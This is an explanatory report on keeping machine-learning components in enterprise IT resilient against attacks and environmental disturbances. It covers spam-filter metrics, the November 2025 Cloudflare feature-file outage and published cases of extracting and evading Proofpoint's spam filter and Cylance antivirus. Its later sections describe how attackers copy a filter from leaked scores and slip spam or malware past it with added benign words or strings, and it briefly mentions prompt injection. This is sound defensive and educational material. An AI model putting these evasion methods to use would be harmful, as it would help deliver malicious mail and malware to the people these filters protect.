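# Securing machine-learning components in enterprise IT against attacks and changing conditions

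## What a machine-learning component is and what can disturb it

A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes from examples. Its developers collect inputs for which they know the correct answer, called the label, and a training program adjusts a set of numbers until the model's answers match most of the labels. Organisations run such models inside their IT systems to sort mail, score payments for fraud, look for malware, raise alarms about hospital patients and draft text for office staff. A model needs data feeds, code and hardware to produce answers, and a machine-learning component is the model together with these parts. The operator is the organisation that runs the component and is responsible for its failures, whether or not it built the model.

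Machine-learning components fail because someone attacks them or because something around them changes without ill intent, such as when a supplier alters a data feed, customers change their habits, or a processor wears out. These unintended changes are called environmental disturbances. Some of the work of preparing for attacks and disturbances is what administrators already do for databases and web servers, and some is specific to machine learning. A spam filter is a useful first example because most people have used one, and because the filter in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, failed twice within a week in April 2025 without anyone attacking it.

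### The parts of a spam filter

When a message arrives, a piece of code called the feature pipeline turns it into features, each of them one measured property: the age of the sender's domain, the number of links, the presence of certain words. In the simplest kind of filter, training has given every feature a weight, and the model adds up the products:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the features, w₁ to wₙ the weights and b a constant. The mail system quarantines the message if the score s is above a threshold. Larger models replace the sum with a far more complicated function, but the sequence from message to features to score to action stays the same.

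*Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) adopts the notion of an asset from the ISO/IEC 27000 family of security standards, where it means anything that has value to an organisation and therefore needs protection. The paper lists data sources, datasets, trained models and programs as separate assets. This separation is useful to operators because each part tends to have its own owner, version and way of failing.

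A spam filter's training data is an archive of old messages, labeled by analysts and by users who press the "report spam" button. A data team owns the archive, and a dated snapshot serves as its version. The archive fails when labels are wrong or when it lacks some kind of legitimate mail that the filter will later receive. The model file holds the weights and belongs to whoever trained it, often an outside vendor. It typically fails when a new version does worse than the last on some part of the mail. According to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025), a post on an IT blog, the model in Exchange Online marked messages from Gmail accounts as spam from 25 April 2025, and Microsoft had gone back to the previous working version by 1 May. Such a repair requires that someone has kept the earlier file and knows which one it is.

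The feature pipeline is harder to keep track of, because other teams often own the signals that feed it. Suppose a reputation service rates all senders ten points too low, and a model trained on those ratings learns to accept mail from anyone rated above 60. When the service's owners correct the error, a spammer who used to rate 55 rates 65 and gets through, although nobody has changed the model. Sculley, Holt and colleagues warned of such silent improvements in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, drawing on experience at Google. They call the wider problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because when the distribution of one input changes, the weights or the use of all the others may have to change as well.

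The serving software loads the model file, receives requests and returns scores. Its version covers its code, libraries and configuration. It can time out, crash or load the wrong file. Hardware can stop working or, less obviously, keep running but produce bad output. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) mentions faulty graphics processors at Microsoft that kept answering requests but produced gibberish. The last part is the mail system, which acts on the score. The operator's administrators own it and must decide in advance what it does when no score arrives: deliver everything (fail open), hold everything back (fail closed), or carry on with the last version that worked (fail stale).

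Most of a machine-learning system is ordinary software. Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system may be at most 5 per cent machine-learning code, and they call the rest glue code.

### What differs from ordinary code

Training data, rather than rules written by a programmer, mostly determine what a machine-learning model does. The same spam-filter program trained on a different mail archive becomes a different filter, so a reviewer who reads the code learns little about which messages it will stop. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) identifies this dependence on data as one of the two main differences from classical software, the other being that learning involves chance. The white paper comes from a French working group of aircraft, rail and car companies that studied the obstacles to certifying such software as safe.

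The reviewer also lacks a full specification to check it against. Delseny and colleagues try to write one for a pedestrian detector. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Using "person" instead includes them, but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", which needs a definition too. Spam is no easier to define, since one reader may want a newsletter that another considers junk. Delseny and colleagues concede that every non-mathematical definition has this weakness. The problem is worse here because the concept is so far removed from the pixels or characters that the system receives. They therefore treat the training dataset as part of the specification. A mislabelled message is then an error in the requirements, which testing the code will not reveal.

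A wrong answer also looks just like a right one. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that serves language models, separates loud failures, such as crashes and timeouts, from silent ones, where the server returns its normal success code and passes every health check but the answer is useless. Chen and colleagues found that in Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024, people rather than monitoring tools reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative-AI services, against 13.7 per cent in other cloud services. Silent failures are not the only cause of this gap. Of the generative-AI services, 45.9 per cent were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors had been adapted from tools for other kinds of service, so the gap may well have narrowed since.

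Hand-written criteria can misjudge mail as silently as a machine-learning model can. In February 2026 Exchange Online again quarantined legitimate messages, which Microsoft attributed to its "ever-evolving criteria" for suspicious mail, as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026). Models are harder to repair, because an engineer can read a bad rule and correct the faulty line, but a model has no such line. Engineers must usually restore an older version, retrain the model or add a separate rule to work around the fault.

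Fewer recorded failures are peculiar to models than one might expect. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviewed outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines and found that most were not about machine learning but had more to do with running a pipeline across many machines. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, infrastructure caused 27.2 per cent, configuration 24.5 per cent and code bugs 21.5 per cent, while misuse by customers and mistakes by operators caused the rest. However, these counts cover only events that somebody noticed. *FailureAtlas* notes that post-mortems and issue trackers under-count silent failures because most deployments cannot detect them.

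### Counting right and wrong answers

To notice a silent failure an operator has to compare verdicts with labels. Take 10,000 messages, of which 2,000 are spam, and an invented filter with these results:

| | Filter quarantines | Filter delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1,800 | 200 |
| Legitimate | 40 | 7,960 |

The 40 legitimate messages in quarantine are false positives. The false-positive rate is their share of all legitimate mail, here 0.5 per cent. Precision is the share of quarantined messages that are spam, here 1,800 out of 1,840, or 97.8 per cent. Recall is the share of all spam that the filter quarantines, here 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90 per cent. Lowering the threshold quarantines more spam but also more legitimate mail, so recall usually rises while precision falls.

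Precision also depends on how much spam there is. If spam falls to 200 messages in 10,000 and the filter's error rates for spam and legitimate mail stay the same, it catches 180 spam messages and wrongly holds 49 of the 9,800 legitimate ones, so precision drops to 79 per cent. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less useful here, because a filter that delivered everything would score 98 per cent.

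Without labels, the operator sees only the column totals, 1,840 quarantined and 8,160 delivered, and learns of the errors when recipients complain. Totals can also hide a serious failure in one group of messages. If Gmail users had sent 100 of the 8,000 legitimate messages and the filter suddenly blocked every one, the overall false-positive rate would still be below 2 per cent. For this reason, Sculley and colleagues recommend metrics for separate slices of the data.

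### Resilience, robustness and reliability

These figures describe a filter on a given day's mail. Resilience concerns whether the whole mail system gets through a bad day. In *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021) argue that organisations should ensure the resilience of AI systems as they would for any other critical IT asset, though they acknowledge that it may be harder to assess because many models are opaque. Their short position paper includes a survey and a research agenda but reports no tests. Its most useful contribution for an operator is a definition.

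Eigner and colleagues base their definition of resilience on the glossary of the US standards body NIST, which lists a dozen or so versions that do not quite agree. One, from a guide to risk assessment, covers only systems under attack. Another, from a guide to contingency planning, covers any known or unknown change to the environment. The combined definition describes resilience as the ability of an information system to reduce the magnitude, impact or duration of disruptive events, whether attacks, accidents or other changes. The system does this by anticipating and preparing for such events, keeping essential functions going through them, even in a degraded state, and recovering fully in a time that suits the organisation's mission. This breadth matters for machine learning because the attack-only version would not cover a spam filter that becomes less accurate as legitimate mail changes.

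By this standard, the Gmail episode had mixed results. Microsoft had prepared by having a working version to go back to. Administrators could write their own rules to let Gmail messages through, so the system remained usable in a degraded mode. Recovery took about six days, and whether that is acceptable depends on whose mail was quarantined. Eigner and colleagues also hold that no AI system is resilient if its users fundamentally mistrust it or nobody takes responsibility for it, but they set this wider view aside to focus on the technical one.

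Robustness is a narrower property, the degree to which a model's answers stay correct when its inputs change, by chance or on purpose. If a spammer writes "inv0ice" for "invoice" and the spam filter still flags the message, the model is robust to that substitution, but perhaps to no other. Definitions vary widely. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) collects some that refer to swapped words, unforeseen shifts in the data and even errors in the model's own parameters, while *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) applies the word to the whole system and to changes in operating conditions as well as inputs. A vendor's claim that a model is "robust" therefore means little unless the vendor specifies which change the model withstands and how large a change.

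*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats reliability as whether people can depend on a system to do its job for a given length of time under specified operating conditions. A claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of those conditions, and evidence. That evidence is no longer valid when the model, the data or the surrounding tools change. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) distinguishes reliability, which is about making failure improbable, from resilience, which includes adapting and recovering once conditions have become uncertain.

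Engineers of certified systems sometimes use "resilience" in a weaker sense. Delseny and colleagues treat it as a synonym for fault tolerance, the ability to keep operating after a fault or error. They note that the usual definition in dependability research is slightly more specific: users can justifiably go on trusting the service when it faces changes, including attacks and heavier load. They also usefully relate resilience to robustness by describing three zones around the conditions for which developers trained a model. In the first, the model still answers correctly because it is robust. In the second, the model fails, but other mechanisms, such as a monitor or a simpler backup, keep the whole system from failing. In the third, the system fails too. An operator who cannot make the model more robust can often still widen the range of conditions the system can handle.

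### A grid of disturbances

Two questions sort most of what can go wrong: is there an adversary, and which part does the trouble reach first?

| Part | With an adversary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoning | Wrong labels, gaps in the archive |
| Model file | Poisoning, theft | Faulty new version |
| Live inputs and feature pipeline | Evasion, prompt injection | Drift, pipeline faults |
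| Serving software and hardware | Break-in, deliberate overload | Bugs, hardware faults |
| System that acts on the answer | Stolen administrator account | Badly chosen threshold |

In poisoning, an attacker tampers with training data or the model itself so that the model misbehaves later. In evasion, the attacker changes only the inputs, as when a spammer rewords a message until its score falls below the threshold. Prompt injection applies to language models, which may follow text in a document or email as if it were an instruction from the user. Drift is a change in the world that the inputs reflect. In data drift, the mix of mail shifts; in concept drift, the same features come to mean something else, as when fraudsters adopt a phrase from honest invoices. A pipeline fault delivers missing, duplicated or wrongly scaled features to a working model. A hardware fault makes a processor or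 memory chip return a wrong number or none.

An operator cannot always tell from the row where to put the defence. Kawamoto and colleagues stress that poisoning can happen while developers collect data and do its damage only once the system is in operation, so an operator needs controls on several assets, not just the running system. They also report that no known training method yields a model that answers correctly on every adversarial input, meaning one an attacker designs to cause a wrong answer. Some of the protection against evasion therefore has to sit outside the model, for instance in limits on who may send it inputs. The columns can also be hard to apply, because an operator sees symptoms before causes. Chen and colleagues observe that strange output can come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a code defect or misuse.

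Information security has three traditional aims, and each disturbance in the grid threatens at least one of them. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information, integrity means that information and the system's behaviour are correct and free of tampering, and availability means that the service is there when people need it. Evasion and drift damage the integrity of the filter's verdicts. A deliberate overload, or a crash in a mail system that fails closed, makes the service unavailable. Kawamoto and colleagues class model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers, as a threat to confidentiality. They point out that poisoning can threaten all three aims, since tampered data can also make a model waste computing power or leak what it learned.

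One failure can affect all three aims without an attack on the filter. Between 22 and 24 April 2025, the Exchange Online model flagged legitimate Adobe messages, so its verdicts were wrong and some recipients did not receive their mail. Microsoft said the messages resembled ones that spammers use, which makes the failure hard to assign to just one of the grid's two columns. At about the same time, Defender XDR, Microsoft's threat-detection product, wrongly treated links to Adobe's document cloud as malicious. Links to private documents then went to ANY.RUN, an outside malware-analysis service. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, users uploaded more than a thousand files with sensitive data from hundreds of companies before ANY.RUN made the analyses private.

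## How a faulty feature file for a bot detector took down Cloudflare in November 2025

A fault in a feature pipeline can stop services unrelated to the model's task. On 18 November 2025, one such fault cut off most of the traffic through Cloudflare, a company that passes requests between websites and their visitors, stores copies of pages and filters out attacks. Visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages for about three hours. In a post-mortem dated the same day, Cloudflare (2025) called the outage its worst since 2019.

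The machine-learning component involved was Bot Management. Its model gives every request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or a program sent the request. Customers write rules that admit or block traffic based on this score. A configuration file lists the features the model uses. Cloudflare regenerates this feature file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network, because people who run bots change their methods quickly.

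### From a permission change to error pages

Cloudflare builds the feature file by querying a cluster of servers that run the ClickHouse database. Users of the cluster normally query tables in a database called `default`, which fetch their data from tables in another database, `r0`. Until that morning, a user who asked which columns existed saw only those in `default`. At 11:05 UTC Cloudflare's engineers began changing permissions so that users could see the columns in `r0` as well. The engineers wanted queries to run under each user's own account instead of a shared one, so that one user's bad query could not affect the others.

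The query behind the feature file depended on the old behaviour. Its main part was:

`SELECT name, type FROM system.columns WHERE table = 'http_requests_features'`

The query specified a table but not a database. Once `r0` became visible, the query returned the columns of both databases, and the number of rows more than doubled. The condition `database = 'default'` would have excluded the duplicates, but it would have made no difference while users could see only one database.

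The permission change reached the database servers gradually, so the query that ran every five minutes produced a good or a bad file depending on which server handled it. If half the servers had the change and the query was equally likely to reach any of them, half the files would be bad on average. There would also be a one-in-eight chance of three good files in a row, which would look like fifteen minutes of recovery. Eventually every server had the change and every file was bad. Releasing the change gradually gave little protection because each bad file went to the whole network at once.

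The proxy, the software that routes customers' traffic, reserves memory for the model's features in advance and accepts at most 200. The model used about 60, well below the limit, but the bad file had more than 200. Cloudflare does not give the exact number. Its statement that the file doubled in size does not explain the excess, since doubling 60 features would give only about 120.

The code checked the limit and returned an error when the file exceeded it. However, the next step used `unwrap`, a function in the Rust programming language that extracts a successful result but crashes the thread if it finds an error instead. The proxy then answered visitors with 5xx codes, which web servers use to report their own failures. Other products that relied on the proxy also failed, including Workers KV, a storage service, and Access, which checks people's identity before they can reach a company's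 internal applications.

### The quieter failure in the old proxy

At the time, Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one, and both versions read the bad file. The new version returned errors. The old one kept running but could not compute bot scores properly and gave every request a score of zero. Because low scores indicate bots, customers on the old version who blocked requests below some threshold turned away large numbers of real visitors. Customers on that version whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing.

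An engineer watching for 5xx codes would have missed this second failure. In a customer's records, a wrongly blocked visitor looks the same as a bot that the rule correctly blocked. A sudden rise in blocked requests could mean that the detector is broken or that a wave of bots has arrived, and the customer would normally use the bot score to find out which. Underwood (2021), who founded Google's reliability team for machine-learning systems, warns in the talk *Nothing to Recommend It* that model quality is so hard to monitor that the public is often the first to discover an incident.

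An operator could have detected the zeros without labels by watching the distribution of scores. Scores normally vary from request to request, so an alarm on the share of requests with the same score would have gone off within minutes. An operator can also send a test request from an ordinary browser through each version of the proxy every minute and check that it still scores as human. Customers could protect themselves with rules that treat a score of zero separately from other low scores.

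The outage also weakened Cloudflare's mail filtering. The filter temporarily lost access to a source of IP reputation data, which made spam detection less accurate, and some checks for newly registered domains stopped working. Mail kept arriving as usual, and Cloudflare found no critical effect on customers.

### Why the engineers suspected an attack

The errors came and went as good and bad versions of the file replaced each other. Internal errors do not usually behave this way, so the team at first took the outage for an attack. Attackers had recently used a botnet called Aisuru to flood networks with very large volumes of traffic, and engineers worried in their incident chat that this was another such attack. Then Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely on outside infrastructure, also went down. This was a coincidence, but it made some of the team suspect that someone was targeting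 both Cloudflare's systems and its status page.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Database permission change begins |
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Workers KV and Access fall back to an older proxy |
| 13:37 | Team concentrates on restoring an earlier feature file |
| 14:24 | Team stops new feature files and finishes testing an old one |
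| 14:30 | Good file in place worldwide, most traffic flowing |
| 17:06 | All services back to normal |

Cloudflare detected the problem in three minutes, but more than two hours passed before the team focused on the feature file. Engineers spent part of that time on Workers KV, whose slow responses were the first symptom they saw, and tried limiting accounts and redirecting traffic. The timing of the failures might have helped them, because a network that breaks and recovers only at five-minute intervals suggests a scheduled job more than an attacker. A list of recent changes would have included the change to database permissions.

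Engineers put a known good file into the distribution queue and restarted the proxy, and service recovered worldwide six minutes after the successful test. They spent the next two and a half hours restarting other services and handling the load as users returned. Between 14:40 and 15:30, for instance, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard where customers change their settings.

### What Cloudflare changed

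Cloudflare had another global outage on 5 December, after engineers made an urgent change to a security tool to protect customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. 28 per cent of the applications behind the network failed for about 25 minutes. The company then put repairs ahead of all other work in a programme it named "Code Orange: Fail Small". Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May that the programme was complete, after a little more than two quarters.

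Both outages began with a configuration change that reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare already used staged rollout for its software, releasing each change to a small share of traffic and continuing only if measurements stayed healthy. The team that owns a service chooses the measurements and the pace. New software goes first to employees, then to free customers and then to a growing share of everyone else. If a measurement goes out of bounds, the system automatically rolls back to the previous version. A new tool, Snapstone, now applies the same procedure to configuration, including data files like the one that failed in November.

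A staged rollout catches only the faults that its measurements reveal. If engineers had tracked only error rates during a staged rollout on the old proxy, the bad file would have passed every stage even though bot scores fell to zero. Engineers rolling out a machine-learning component therefore also need to track the model's output, such as the distribution of scores and the share of requests that customers' rules block.

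Cloudflare also changed how its proxy handles a bad file. If the proxy cannot read a new file, it now fails stale by keeping the old one, or fails open if it has none. In its December plan, Cloudflare identified two places where such a fallback would probably have spared customers the November outage. The code that read the file could have used validated default values, though this would have lost the model's latest adjustments. If that failed, the proxy could have carried on without the bot module and given requests a passable classification. A component that fails stale can run on an old file for weeks without anyone noticing, so operators who rely on this fallback need an alarm on the file's age.

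Cloudflare had trusted the feature file because its own systems produced it. After the outage, it decided to check such files as strictly as user input. A few simple checks would have stopped the faulty file: no feature may appear twice, the number of features must be within the proxy's limit, and a person must review any file much longer than the previous one. Loading the file into a spare proxy before publishing it would also have exposed the crash. Machine-learning engineers were already familiar with such checks. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) describes widely used pipeline software, such as Google's TFX, that includes steps for validating data and models. *SRE for ML* (Underwood, 2021) lists events that should count as violations of a service's targets, including data that is "too big" and a model that will not load.

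Structural checks would miss a file that has the right 60 features but one of them on the wrong scale. To catch this fault, an operator can replay a few thousand recorded requests with known labels and compare the model's errors with those from the previous file. McGlohon, in *Demystifying ML in Production*, recommends testing each new model on labelled data in this way and automatically checking the features for anomalies.

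Cloudflare has turned the lessons into internal rules called the Codex, and AI tools check all of the company's code for violations. One rule bans `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts. In the post-mortem, Cloudflare also promised more global kill switches, which turn a feature off everywhere at once. A kill switch has to bypass the staged rollout to be useful in an emergency, so using one is the same kind of instant worldwide change that started both outages. Operators should therefore test in advance how the rest of the system behaves when they use a kill switch.

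The outage also locked some Cloudflare engineers out of the tools they needed, because the company protects its internal systems with its own products. Customers could not log in to the dashboard to change their bot rules, because the login page depended on Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that was down. The company has since built backup ways of authorising staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026.

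Cloudflare expects that the November change would now reach only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the problem. That is plausible, since several of the new measures would each have limited the damage. But the repairs carried risk too. On 20 February 2026, during the programme, Cloudflare accidentally withdrew the internet routes of some customers who bring their own IP addresses (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). The outage lasted six hours and seven minutes and affected 25 per cent of these customers' address blocks, according to Cyber Security News' *Cloudflare Down* (2026). VPN Central's *Cloudflare Faces 6-Hour Global Outage from BYOIP Config Error* reports that the faulty task was part of Code Orange, and that an empty value in a query caused servers to queue every match for deletion. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20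 Cloudflare outage*, points out that the engineers were automating a dangerous manual operation to make changes safer, but the automation had an undiscovered bug.

### Fast updates against safe releases

Cloudflare had good reason to send out feature files so quickly, because every extra stage in a rollout gives attackers more time. In a four-stage rollout with five minutes between stages, the last customers would receive each file fifteen minutes after the first. Since a new file appears every five minutes, four versions would be in use at once. Such overlap is manageable, given that Cloudflare made more than 50 overlapping releases in one week to Workers, its service for running customers' code.

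A fifteen-minute delay matters little if bot operators change their methods once a day, but a great deal if attackers are already exploiting a new vulnerability, as in December. Strict health measurements can add to the delay, since a false alarm rolls back a good update and leaves the old defence in place. Cloudflare lets each team choose its own waiting times and tolerances, and it updates its least critical customer groups faster and more often than its most critical ones.

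Operators can also vary the rollout speed according to what has changed. A file with the same features and similar values could go out quickly once it passes the automatic checks, while a file that adds or removes features would go out more slowly. The November file would have failed the automatic checks. Operators also need a fast way to roll back a bad file. In November, the same system that spread the bad file worldwide delivered the good one within minutes.

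### When failing open is wrong

Letting traffic through suits a bot detector on most websites, since a few extra bots do less harm than an unreachable site. For other security controls the comparison can come out differently. Let p be the share of requests that are hostile, A the cost of admitting a hostile request and B the cost of turning away a legitimate one. Failing open costs less on average when

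p × A < (1 − p) × B

Suppose a web shop's bot detector fails when 30 per cent of requests come from bots, each bot request costs the shop a penny and each lost shopper costs it 20 pence. Letting every request through (failing open) costs 0.3 pence per request, while blocking every request (failing closed) costs 14 pence. For a bank whose fraud detector has stopped working, the better choice can be different. If 0.1 per cent of payments are fraudulent, the average loss is £800 and delaying an honest payment costs 50 pence, failing open costs 80 pence per payment and failing closed costs about 50 pence, so the bank should hold payments back even though nearly all are honest.

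These figures are invented and optimistically assume that p stays the same during the failure. Criminals who learn that a fraud detector is down will send more fraudulent payments. If they can also cause the failure, for example with an input that crashes the detector, failing open lets them switch off the control. Cloudflare Access is a clear case for failing closed. During the November outage, people who could not prove their identity saw an error page, and none of them reached the application behind it. People who had already logged in could carry on working.

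Often an operator can avoid both extremes. The bank could release small payments to known recipients and hold the rest for a person to check. Such fixed rules are common. The engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) used elaborate ones to prevent incorrect outputs, along with rollbacks and on-call staff. An operator needs to choose the fallback beforehand, because people under pressure will otherwise improvise one. The day after the outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for organisations that had worked around it, such as who approved their emergency routing changes, whether staff had moved work to personal devices, and whether anyone planned to undo these measures. A workaround that bypasses Cloudflare also bypasses its filtering, so a site kept online this way has in effect failed open.

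### How typical the outage was

The November fault had little to do with machine learning. If the file had listed blocked addresses instead of features, the same query could have duplicated its rows and the same kind of limit could have crashed the proxy. Most of the Google outages that Papasian and Underwood reviewed also had little to do with machine learning. According to the Stanford course notes *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), their study covered 96 failures over 15 years, of which 60 had causes not directly related to machine learning. McGlohon, a Google colleague, describes 30 per cent of the causes in the same study as "inherent to ML" and 40 per cent as "inherent to distributed systems", which spread their work over many machines.

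The two accounts differ slightly, since 36 failures out of 96 is 37.5 per cent, perhaps because causes "inherent to" machine learning are a narrower category than those directly related to it. The other two figures do not have to add up to 100 per cent, because Papasian and Underwood sorted outages separately by whether they concerned machine learning and whether they concerned distribution. In both accounts, machine learning is responsible for roughly a third of failures. McGlohon's examples of the more common causes include badly validated rollouts and unexpected interactions between systems, and Cloudflare's outage involved both.

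One pipeline at one company is a narrow basis for a general claim, and the proportions may change. The Stanford notes predict that ordinary software failures will make up a smaller share as tools for running models mature. Chen and colleagues studied more recent incidents at Microsoft, but they sort causes differently, so their results do not settle the question. By symptom, 49.8 per cent of the severe incidents in generative-AI services were degraded performance, 35.7 per cent were failed deployments and 14.5 per cent were invalid output from the model. Incidents in these services took about 70 per cent longer to bring under control than those in other cloud services. Engineers resolved only 7.6 per cent of the severe incidents by changing code. Bugs in code had caused far more of them, but a rollback or another quick measure restored service sooner.

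In 2021 Underwood described a machine-learning platform as almost just another distributed system, which needs monitoring, testing and incident response. But four years later, Murphy and Underwood argued in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* that standard engineering techniques do not transfer easily to models. A staged rollout may need a long time to show whether a new model is better, because the model's behaviour depends on what users do, and users' behaviour changes over the same period. Models may also influence one another, which leaves no stable baseline for comparison.

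The two positions are compatible if one separates faults in the system around a model from faults in the model's answers. Counting rows would have caught Cloudflare's bad file, but no such simple check shows that a model has become slightly worse at recognising bots. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners did not monitor their models' performance in production. Faults in a model's answers can also be harder to repair. Cloudflare needed six minutes to distribute an old feature file, whereas building a new version of a large model can take months and cost millions of dollars. It is therefore worth preparing for a quick rollback, which requires the previous model along with the feature file and software it needs.

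## How researchers copied and evaded Proofpoint's spam filter

Security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers copied the machine-learning spam filter in Proofpoint Email Protection, a product that checks companies' incoming mail. They used the copy to write messages that the real filter scored favourably. They presented the work on 7 September 2019, according to the conference listing for their talk, DerbyCon's *42* (2019).

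Proofpoint's product wrote spam scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Outsiders were not supposed to see these scores, but some companies let mail for non-existent addresses pass through the filter to their own mail server, which returned it to the sender as undeliverable, headers included. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) identifies these returned messages as the source of the leak. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) provides sets of scored messages and code that trains a copy of the filter on them. MITRE D3FEND's *Train Proxy via Replication* describes the general method, in which an attacker repeatedly queries a model and uses its answers as labels to train a separate model. The attacker can then experiment on the copy without the target noticing.

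A filter is much easier to copy if it shows numerical scores, which provide far more information than a verdict of "spam" or "not spam". If a linear filter gives a message 4.0, and gives the same message 3.5 after the sender adds the word "agenda", the weight of "agenda" is −0.5. A linear filter with n features has n weights and a constant, so an attacker can calculate all of them from n + 1 well-chosen scores. An attacker can only approximate more complicated models, but an approximation is often good enough.

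### Why the flaw got a low severity score

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a numbered entry in a public catalogue of security flaws. The number lets vendors, administrators and scanning tools refer to the same flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the official record from 30 March 2020, describes the copying and gives the attacker's goal as delivering malicious email. It rates the severity 3.7 out of 10, or low, under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry in a Spanish database, also lists a score of 4.3, or medium, under an older version of the system.

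The 3.7 severity score combines several ratings. Anyone on the internet can try the attack without an account, which raises the score, but the attack is complex, which lowers it. MITRE rates the damage to confidentiality as low, and the damage to integrity and availability as none. These ratings account for the filter's leaked scores but not for the evasion they make possible, which damages the filter's integrity. Changing the integrity rating to "low" would raise the severity score to 4.8, which is medium, under the published CVSS formula.

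CVSS also does not record how often an attack works, and neither MITRE nor Proofpoint gives a success rate. The catalogue of weaknesses also fits the flaw poorly. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) files it under "Incorrect Comparison", a category for software that compares two things wrongly, but the description of the flaw mentions no such mistake.

Proofpoint had reasonable arguments for a low score. The copied number was an interim result that the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and the vast majority of customers also ran a newer engine that adapts its scoring to each recipient. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, agree that the risk was low because the researchers had not attacked the other parts of the detection system. But a company that ran only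 the older engine and returned undeliverable mail was more exposed than the typical customer. Proofpoint also does not say how much each update changes. If most of the weights stay the same, most of what an attacker learned from the copy still applies.

### Nine harmless words

The evasion itself is easiest to follow on a linear filter. Suppose a spam message scores +4, the threshold is 0 and each harmless word that the spammer adds contributes −0.5. Eight words bring the score down to exactly 0. A ninth brings it to −0.5, and the message gets through. (On Proofpoint's own scale, low scores meant spam, according to AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), so there the signs would be reversed.)

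In a naive Bayes filter, a common linear type, the weight of a word is the logarithm of how many times more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. A word with a weight of −0.5 is about 1.6 times as common in legitimate mail, and a score of +4 means the odds that a message is spam are about 55 to 1. Adding nine such words reduces the odds to about 0.6 to 1. The filter counts every word as independent evidence, so each of the nine lowers the score by its full weight, even if it is out of place in an advertisement for pills.

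Lowd and Meek tested this trick in their 2005 paper *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. The attacker either guessed good words by comparing public texts with spam, or sent test messages and saw which ones the filter blocked.

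| Attacker's method | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Test until enough good words turn up | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Search for the strongest words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum-entropy filter was more accurate than the other filter on ordinary mail, missing 31 per cent less spam. But an attacker who could send test messages needed fewer words to get past it, because it gave some words very large weights. A buyer who compared the filters only on ordinary mail would have picked the one that was easier to evade. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already padding their mail with them.

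### The same trick against Cylance

In July 2019, two months before the Proofpoint talk, the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it had fooled an antivirus product from Cylance in much the same way. The product used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains that the network used 7,000 features, many of them based on strings (pieces of text) inside the file. A separate mechanism made exceptions for a few dozen families of programs, including a popular online game. The researchers guessed that the network might also treat strings from that game as signs that a file was safe.

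They added the game's strings to the end of malicious files, which ran as before. One hacking tool's score rose from −852 to 999, on a scale from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). The method worked on all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in Cylance's internal tests. At either rate, an attacker could easily find a file that works.

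The product that Skylight Cyber bypassed ran on the customer's own computer, so the researchers could extract the model and score as many files as they liked without training a copy. Raff and colleagues point out that antivirus companies sell to home users, so any attacker can get the same access. They also describe the bypass as a rediscovery of the good-word attack, fourteen years after Lowd and Meek's paper.

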